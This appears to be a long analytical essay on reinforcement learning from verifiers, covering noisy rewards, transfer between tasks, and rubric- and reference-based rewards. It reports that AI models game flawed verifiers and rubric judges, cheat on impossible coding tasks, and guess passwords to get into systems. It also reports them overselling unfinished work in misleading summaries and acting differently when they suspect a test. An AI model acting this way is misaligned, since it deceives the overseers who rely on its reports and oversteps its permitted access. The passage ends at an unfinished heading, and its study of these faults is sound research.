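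Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which cuts the advantage to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the 500-problem test. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed only 30%. These results may not hold for large commercial models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

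Verifier errors do much more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers planted a flaw in the verifier that gave wrong answers credit for containing the word "python". The model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. With a similar flaw that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly", the success rate was 64.3%. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to use it.

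Hogarth and colleagues made the same distinction for people. A learning environment stays kind when the error is random and becomes wicked when there is a systematic mismatch. The similarity is good evidence for premise 2, but a wicked environment is worse for a model because it gets so much practice. Among millions of answers, a few will hit on a flaw in the feedback by chance, and each one earns a reward that makes the next more likely. A student who noticed that a teacher gave full marks for a particular word might exploit it or tell the teacher, whereas the training procedure just makes the model more likely to use the word.

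Commercial training can also reward cheating. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Training rewarded guesses such as "admin123". An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left a way to do it. Anthropic had checked these environments beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of the flaws. It removed the affected environments from future runs. But in a test with new environments, every Claude model it tried guessed at passwords every time.

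### Cheating on impossible tasks

A coding task with no honest solution is a useful test of cheating, because any apparent success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite the system cards for two 2026 models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

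Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not enough. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, a similar instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

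Successful cheating is much rarer in ordinary training. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes in a large group of coding environments, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to cheat far more often, in roughly 20–28% of episodes across recent models, though some of these may have been harmless. Anthropic also says its main behavioural audit may have a blind spot for impossible tasks.

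OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used extremely hard computer-security problems, each planted with a forbidden shortcut. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems without it. The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500.

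Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in small experiments where the model could alter its own verifier. Cheating succeeded most easily when honest work rarely earned a reward. Cheating can therefore be rare on average but much more common on the hardest work.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfidence

Premise 6 is that confidence does not fall along with accuracy, and the usual reward gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If it is 30% sure of an answer, its average reward is 0.3 for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering still has the higher average reward when the model is only 1% sure. The reward also does not depend on how confident the model sounds, so a correct guess gets as much as a well-founded answer.

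Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried a different reward. The model states its confidence *q* along with its answer, and the procedure subtracts the squared error of that confidence, which is the Brier score used for forecasts. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

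*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

A model that is 30% sure and states 30% earns 0.3² = 0.09 on average. If it states 90%, it earns 0.09 − 0.6² = −0.27. The 0.6² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when the stated confidence *q* equals the probability *p* of being right. The remaining *p*² is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model no longer has to trade accuracy against honest confidence. Abstaining still earns no more than answering, but a weak guess now comes with low stated confidence.

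Some ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer at 30% confidence would score about −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each question came with ten paragraphs and needed facts from two of them, but for most questions the team removed one or both of those two. A well-calibrated model would be less sure when the facts were missing. The team then tested the trained models on six other question sets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

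| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error on the trained task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Under the usual reward, the model became more accurate on the trained task but stayed overconfident on every task. Its calibration error on the trained task fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but these are the figures one would expect from a model that reports 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Such a model has an error of 0.37 if 63% of its answers are right, and 0.46 if 54% are right. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

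The new reward almost eliminated the problem on the trained task and roughly halved it on six other tasks, with little loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to cause overconfidence. But this reward needs a verifier to supply *c*, and the six other tasks also had answer keys. The experiment cannot show whether the improvement would extend to questions without answer keys.

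Newer models are better calibrated, at least on questions with known answers. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) describes work with researchers at Princeton in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt at a reasoning and web-search benchmark. Earlier models were overconfident at every confidence level. GPT-5.4 and the latest Claude models were not consistently overconfident at any level and, if anything, underconfident. But progress has not been uniform, as Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

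### Overselling work that is hard to check

Outside question-and-answer tests, a model conveys confidence mainly through what it says about its work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this most often on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. He almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

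Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model said it had not.

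Greenblatt suspects the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader misses a skipped section but penalises a visible failure, a model scores higher by silently skipping the hard part than by trying it and failing. This explanation fits the experiments with flawed verifiers, but it remains a guess because outsiders cannot inspect commercial training. He also says he gives models unusually hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, so most users probably see these faults less often.

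The developers' figures suggest that such faults are shrinking. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. In the environments that its models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In another Anthropic test, quoted in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports on coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to mention that its search tool was broken ten times as often.

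This is strong evidence that overselling is not a permanent feature of these models, but it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, because each test measures only faults that a judge can recognise. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning included references to possibly being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

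Greenblatt makes the same distinction in his forecast. He gave a 70% chance that the faults he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. But he thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

The pattern resembles Kahneman's illusion of validity, in that a convincing account hides weak performance and the problem continues because no clear result exposes it. But Kahneman sincerely believed in his judgments, while Greenblatt's models often described the fault correctly as soon as he asked. So at least some of the time, the models could recognise the fault but didn't report it until asked. A developer can change what a model reports by changing the reward, and a user can get some of the same benefit by asking whether the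 work is complete.

But asking is not a reliable test. Greenblatt found that a model sometimes took a request to look for problems as a hint that there was one, and once it kept asking where the problem was when none existed. He also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They caught many faults, but the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded them that the work was sound, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

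## Whether skill learned with a verifier carries over to other tasks

Premise 4 is that skill learned with a verifier carries over only weakly to tasks that call for judgment. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner wrote that how far AI gets in the next couple of years would largely depend on two questions, one of which was how much gains in automatically graded areas would "spill over" into other tasks. *AI in 2025*, a review from the end of that year, still called the answer unclear after two years of trying.

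Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and far when the two have little in common. For a model trained on competition mathematics, transfer to a different mathematics exam is near, transfer to programming is further, and transfer to advice on pension reform is very far. The terms are imprecise because nobody has a scale for measuring how similar two tasks are.

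### What practice does for people outside the practised task

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it. They improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size, and 30% as much on larger rectangles. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

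In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. The master had learned the patterns of chess but had not gained a better general memory.

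Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet looked for far transfer in studies of schoolchildren. Their 2016 meta-analysis of 24 studies found that chess lessons raised academic and cognitive scores by about 0.34 standard deviations, but hardly any of the studies had compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity. In 2020 they combined 54 studies of music training, which included nearly 7,000 children. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, but it fell to about zero once they accounted for the quality of the study designs.

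Skills that people learn have so far transferred only weakly to other tasks, even when the practice came with excellent feedback. This makes premise 4 plausible for models but doesn't settle it, because a model already trained on most of the internet may have more knowledge for new training to connect with than a child learning chess does.

### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

Yin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the premise. Comparisons between models usually don't separate the effect of the problems a model practised on from the effect of the kind of reward it got. Yin's team varied the two separately and kept the rest of the training procedure almost the same. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model with no post-training, on 5,000 prompts, repeated 15 times.

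The prompts came from one of three pools or from a mixture of them. The first pool contained competition mathematics problems. The second contained web questions on many subjects, mostly science and engineering, each with a reference answer. The third contained ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model.

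The team then tested every copy on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and a set of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval). In AlpacaEval, another AI model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
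| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

There was a lot of transfer between mathematics and other tasks. Mathematics training with a verifier raised programming scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and raised the AlpacaEval score about sevenfold. Chat training, which included hardly any mathematics and used no answer key, raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did. It fell behind only on the hardest competition problems, scoring 11.7% against 14.3%.

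But conversation improved much less than it did with chat training. The model scored 29.7% on AlpacaEval after ten passes through the mathematics problems and 29.9% after fifteen. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, reached 30.3%. Yin's web-question run was improving much more slowly than the chat run, but it was still improving when it ended, so the exact limit of the gain is uncertain.

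The table also bears on why the gain stopped. Replacing the verifier with a reward model on the same mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics with chat added 26.9. Most of the shortfall therefore came from a lack of practice at conversation, and much less from the verifier itself. This is ordinary weak transfer of the sort that Thorndike measured. (The experiment can't include chat prompts with a verifier, because nobody has an answer key for a request to recommend a hotel.)

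### How much of the gain was new skill

The experiments with random rewards showed that training can raise a score by drawing out something already in the model. Only new skill that carries over to other tasks would give us much reason to hope that a verifier can teach judgment. It is hard to tell from test scores whether a model has learned a new skill, and several of Yin's results suggest that much of the improvement came from drawing out what was already there.

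The untrained model often failed to behave like an assistant. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, a quarter of its responses ran to the length limit, compared with only 3% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons, even if its judgment has not improved.

The team also repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%, and training on web questions raised it to 23.0%. Chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1%, so very little carried over from the verifier to conversation. This result deserves more weight than the sevenfold rise, because the models people use have had this kind of instruction training. However, this is only one small model, and training with the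 verifier also did little to improve its mathematics, so it had less new skill to transfer.

In mathematics, researchers can separate the two explanations by letting a model try each problem many times. If the untrained model eventually solves as many problems as the trained one, training has mainly made success more reliable. On three years of competition problems, mathematics training raised the share solved at the first attempt from 7.7% to 14.3%. With 32 attempts, the untrained model solved 33.3% and the trained model 38.9%. The trained model could solve some problems that the untrained one probably couldn't, but most of the improvement was in reliability. On the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model did better with 32 attempts, solving 36.7% against 30.0%, but this is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

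### What the AlpacaEval score leaves out

The judge in these comparisons was a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Replacing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the score for the mathematics run from 29.9% to 8.9% and the score for the chat run from 61.2% to 21.9%. The absolute scores therefore depend on the judge, but the chat run scored higher with both.

Both judges use a preference between two answers as a proxy for quality. The reward model in the chat run was also built to predict preferences, and a model can learn to game such a reward model, so some of that run's lead may reflect skill at pleasing judges. Training with a verifier gives a model no practice at this. The chat run's answers were also longer, though it still led after an adjustment for length and formatting.

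None of this tests judgment in the sense that premise 4 requires. People can tell fairly well whether a hotel recommendation is helpful, but telling whether a safety argument holds is quite different. The experiments also used single responses with no extended reasoning, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. That model showed much the same pattern, scoring 35.6% on AlpacaEval after mathematics training and 63.6% after chat training.

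### When mathematics training does harm

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied over 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains to other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the team then ran an experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning with an answer key or imitation of a larger model's worked solutions.

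Imitation raised the model's average on mathematics from 27.7% to 49.8% but lowered its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 21.1%. On one of these, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average to 53.8% and the average on the four other tests to 53.2%.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activity had moved on mathematics problems and got 8.5 for reinforcement learning, compared with 19.2 and 21.4 for two versions of imitation. The words that became more likely after reinforcement learning were largely logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted many words with no bearing on the task. If Thorndike was right about shared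 elements, a habit of objecting to one's own argument is a good candidate for an element that mathematics shares with other work.

To compare models, the team defined a transferability index. For each test, take the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and average these gains over a group of tests. The index is then

100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

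An index of 100 would mean that performance on other tasks improved by the same proportion as performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, such as programming and medical questions, and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning. Imitation of step-by-step reasoning had indices of 68.6 and −41.2, respectively.

Nearly all of the far-transfer index of 29.3 comes from one reading-comprehension test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The other relative gains were 9% on common-sense questions, 1% on following instructions and 14% on a test about made-up statements. The four gains average about 52%, and dividing that by the 176% gain in mathematics gives the index. Without the reading-comprehension test, the index would be about 5. A starting score of 10% is so low for such a model that it may largely have been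 failing to answer in the expected form, as Yin's untrained model did.

All these tests also have answer keys. The experiment is good evidence that training with a verifier can improve a model outside mathematics without damaging it, but it provides no evidence about tasks that have no answer key.

### Agents with an open research question

Developers train large commercial models on many kinds of task at once and don't publish versions with one part of the training left out. Outsiders can therefore see what these models do well and badly, but not which part of the training was responsible.

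Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, made such an observation with a method they call shadow evaluation. For each of two research papers that were finished but not yet public, they gave an AI agent the central question and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits for experiments and full access to the web.

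The agent did all the engineering without human help. It understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But the authors rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had tested its hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

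The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds, and none of these self-reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats to its existing findings instead of designing a better study. Current models seem able to produce this kind of criticism, but acting on it well is harder.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't limited to one company's model. But two papers is a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind reviewers have sometimes judged AI work more favorably. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance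 threshold.

Premise 4 predicts this split between engineering and research, but some of the failures had nothing to do with judgment. The agents broke a strict limit on the length of the paper, ignored rules about how long to spend exploring, and finished with over half of their model budget unspent, all of which a program could check. If agents neglect even checkable instructions over several days, part of their trouble must come from the length of the work and not from the lack of a verifier. More training on long tasks could then fix some of what looks like poor judgment.

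### Will broader training generalise?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the gap between tasks with and without verifiers to close as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the present stage with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, an OpenAI model from 2018, learned from a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet and did generalise well. For instance, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and Amodei thinks generalisation will follow in the same way. The added tasks are meant to produce that generalisation, not to teach every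 skill separately.

Patel objected that if models really generalised, it should hardly matter which tasks can be verified. Amodei answered that developers "already see substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Models might master every verifiable task and carry over much of that skill to other tasks, but not enough, though Amodei considers this unlikely.

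The comparison with pretraining is imperfect because OpenAI broadened its text with examples of nearly everything people write about, including the things it later tested, while a developer who adds more verifiable tasks is still adding only verifiable ones. If the tasks that need judgment differ systematically from all of these, more variety won't necessarily make the skills carry over. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes a middle position, arguing that training needs verification but that the resulting skills often work outside the trained area, though less well. It adds that more work is verifiable than one might think, because many large tasks break down into parts that a program can check.

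Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, was more doubtful in November 2025. Speaking to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, only more so.

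The story is persuasive about the two students, but the second also had more talent, and there is no reason given to think that the first would have had a better career with less practice. Patel also suggested that pretraining may already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. Still, the comparison shows that a contest result is weaker evidence of broader skill when someone has prepared for that contest above all else.

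Sutskever suspects that AI companies unintentionally build training tasks that resemble public tests because they want new models to score well on those tests. If he is right, some apparent transfer is direct practice, and published scores overstate how well a model will do on work that nobody has turned into a test. Outsiders can't check this because the companies keep their lists of training tasks private.

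*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes further than Sutskever and describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Ten days after it was published, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so performance on verifiable tasks has kept improving. The two rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues cite for open-ended tasks show a large gap in mid-2026, but showing that the gap is growing would take at least two measurements of open-ended work, made some time apart. The team plans to repeat its evaluations with newer models, and if the scores from expert graders rise quickly, the claim will look wrong.

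### Why good writing proves little

People who expect broad transfer often cite the fact that models write well, although no program can mark an essay. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a fuzzy task but easy to supervise. Readers can tell good prose from bad reliably enough for a developer to train a model on their preferences, or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. Direct practice can therefore explain the skill without any transfer from mathematics.

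Yin's results support this reply. Training with a verifier got the small model to about 30% on AlpacaEval, while direct training on chat got it to 61%. In the model that already followed instructions, training with the verifier added almost nothing. The reply matters because direct training on hard-to-supervise tasks would teach a model people's errors. Nearly all of the model's skill on those tasks would therefore have to come from transfer, and results on writing don't show how much transfer can provide.

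### Counting the extra practice

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, has discussed a more useful way to state the disagreement, using a transfer ratio. Suppose a developer wants a model to reach some level of skill at a target task. The model needs *N*₁ training examples if it practises the target task itself, and *N*₂ if it practises a different task. The transfer ratio is *N*₂/*N*₁. A ratio of 1 means the other task is just as good for practice, and a ratio of 5 means the model needs five times as many examples of it.

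Pfau's example compares training on more olympiad mathematics problems with training on a looser question, such as which of two proofs is clearer. Pfau guessed informally, in an online discussion, that the ratio would most likely be between 3 and 10. The guess was not based on an experiment, and Pfau noted that the ratio would change because more practice in a narrow area brings diminishing returns.

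Yin's figures allow a rough check on a different pair of tasks. With 1,000 chat prompts and a reward model, the four-billion-parameter model reached 34.8% on AlpacaEval. With 5,000 web questions and a verifier, it reached 35.1%. That is a ratio of about 5, inside Pfau's range. But 3,000 chat prompts took the model to 46.4%, and no run that used only a verifier got near that, so the ratio at that level is unknown and may be infinite. General-Reasoner-4B had 230,000 questions and still did worse than the model with 1,000 chat prompts, which makes its ratio at least 230. (Its developers used a different training recipe, so the comparison is loose.)

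The difference between a high ratio and a ceiling matters for premise 4. A developer could make up for a high ratio by paying for ten times as much mathematics, since a verifier can mark millions of answers cheaply, but that won't help if progress on the target task stops at some point however much mathematics the model does. The AlpacaEval results look more like a ceiling, at least for small models that practise one kind of task. Amodei is in effect betting that variety raises the ceiling, and the web questions give that view a little support because they did slightly better than pure mathematics.

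Nobody can yet calculate the ratio for the tasks at issue in alignment research, because it requires a score on the target task. Bowkis and colleagues stress that generalisation can't be measured directly where performance can't be evaluated. They suggest using research problems whose solutions came out after the model's training data ends. A researcher could train models on various easier tasks, ask them to judge each problem as it stood before it was solved, and see which kind of training helped. This test would still cover only problems that people have solved.

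## Rewards for tasks that have no verifier

If skill learned with a verifier carries over only weakly to tasks without one, a developer who wants a model to give good medical advice has to train it on medical questions and needs some way to score the answers. According to Premise 5, nothing in training makes up for the missing verifier. Researchers have tried several substitutes, and most improve the model at first, but problems tend to appear after the model has trained against the same score for a long time.

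### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

*r* = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours if his blood is far too acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units (milliequivalents) but advises giving only about 150 at first, because a rapid correction could harm him. A language model turned the reference answer into seven criteria. The table applies them to an imaginary answer that gets the calculation right but recommends giving all 780 units.

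| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

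A strict judge gives this answer 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. A lenient judge that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. Either score could reinforce bad advice if most other attempts at the same question score lower.

Gunjal's team trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. They got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). Without reference answers, the language model's rubrics gave only 32.0%, so they made good use of expert knowledge but did not replace it.

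Removing the criteria that warn against particular mistakes made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that such criteria are hard to write well because the writer has to anticipate the model's mistakes. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the medical test, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

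*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model learns to exploit its grader. The study also used GPT-4o-mini for rewards, and had three stronger models from different companies mark the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as training went on, all three panel models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

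In about a third of the false credits, the judge gave full credit when only part of a requirement was met, as with the fourth criterion above. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistake but only about a seventh as many. Its rate of false credits in medicine stayed at 15–21% and did not grow.

But even a better judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubrics still preferred it to the version from before training, while judges without rubrics preferred the earlier version. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is probably because these rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain, so a model can score higher by making more claims, including false ones.

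Newer methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice, but this can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

### Comparison with a reference answer

When someone has written a good answer, a judge can compare the model's answer with it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a seven-billion-parameter judge to do this for questions in many subjects, with graded rewards instead of just right or wrong. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way outscored a 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6 points.

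The quality of the judge matters a great deal, even for this simpler job. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) compared judges on 168 difficult cases of deciding whether two mathematical expressions meant the same thing. One small judge agreed with people on 83% of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. The team then used each judge to train Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with such answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the model's average across several tests rose from 13.3% to 31.8%. With the small judge, it fell to 9.5%. Random errors at that rate would normally only slow learning, so the fall suggests that the model had learned to trigger the judge's errors.

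An essay has no single right answer, but its reference can still supply things to check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model pick out the key points in a reference text and a few keywords for each. The score for a key point is

(keywords that the answer shares with the reference, in the same order) / (keywords in whichever text has more).

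The content reward is the average score over the key points. Small programs also check style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the reference uses the keywords "sunlight", "molecules", "scatter" and "blue" in that order. An answer that leaves out "molecules" gets 3/4. The answer "when sunlight hits air molecules, they scatter blue light least" gets 4/4, although it is wrong.

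Despite this weakness, the method did well on five tests of open-ended requests. Training on 10,000 prompts raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, which had no earlier post-training, from 9.6 to 31.1. Using a reward model raised it to 28.8, and using a judge with rubrics raised it to 28.3. But imitating 100,000 reference answers raised it to 30.5, so much of the gain may come from having good references to learn from.

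Reference answers also limit what the model can learn. An answer that is better than the reference can lose marks for being different, and a wrong reference trains the model to repeat the error, just as teachers who believed in the aether would have given better grades to students who said it existed.

### A game with a hidden answer

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a reference by turning the task into a game. Five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one copy, the spy, sees a version with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. The program chose the spy, so it can mark each vote right or wrong, and it uses those marks as the reward that trains the model to vote well.

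The votes also provide the reward for writing. Let *s* be the number of votes against the spy and *m* the average number against the other four players. If the two adjustable weights in the formula are both 1, the spy gets −(*s* − *m*), and another player with *v* votes gets

(*s* − *m*)/4 − (*v* − *m*).

Suppose three players vote for the spy and two vote for the same innocent player. Then *m* is 0.5 and the spy gets −2.5. That innocent player gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so a player can gain only by writing something less suspicious than what the others wrote.

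The team trained Qwen3-4B on story writing with the same game. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them, and for one set of prompts they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 80% of the time. The trained model won 48.9% of comparisons against a model trained on rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge, and its training avoided about $900 in judging costs.

However, only the voting has a known answer. The reward for writing depends on the other players' votes, so it measures quality only to the extent that missing information makes the work worse. That held in a sample of 100 games for each of the two tasks, where GPT-4o gave lower rankings to summaries and stories that drew more votes. But a false belief shared by all five players won't help anyone find the spy, so the game doesn't reward correcting it.

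The skills also transferred unevenly, as premise 4 would predict. Training on summaries made the model better at stories, but after training on a mathematical version of the game, its stories beat the untrained model's in only 40.9% of comparisons.

### Judges that reason before they score

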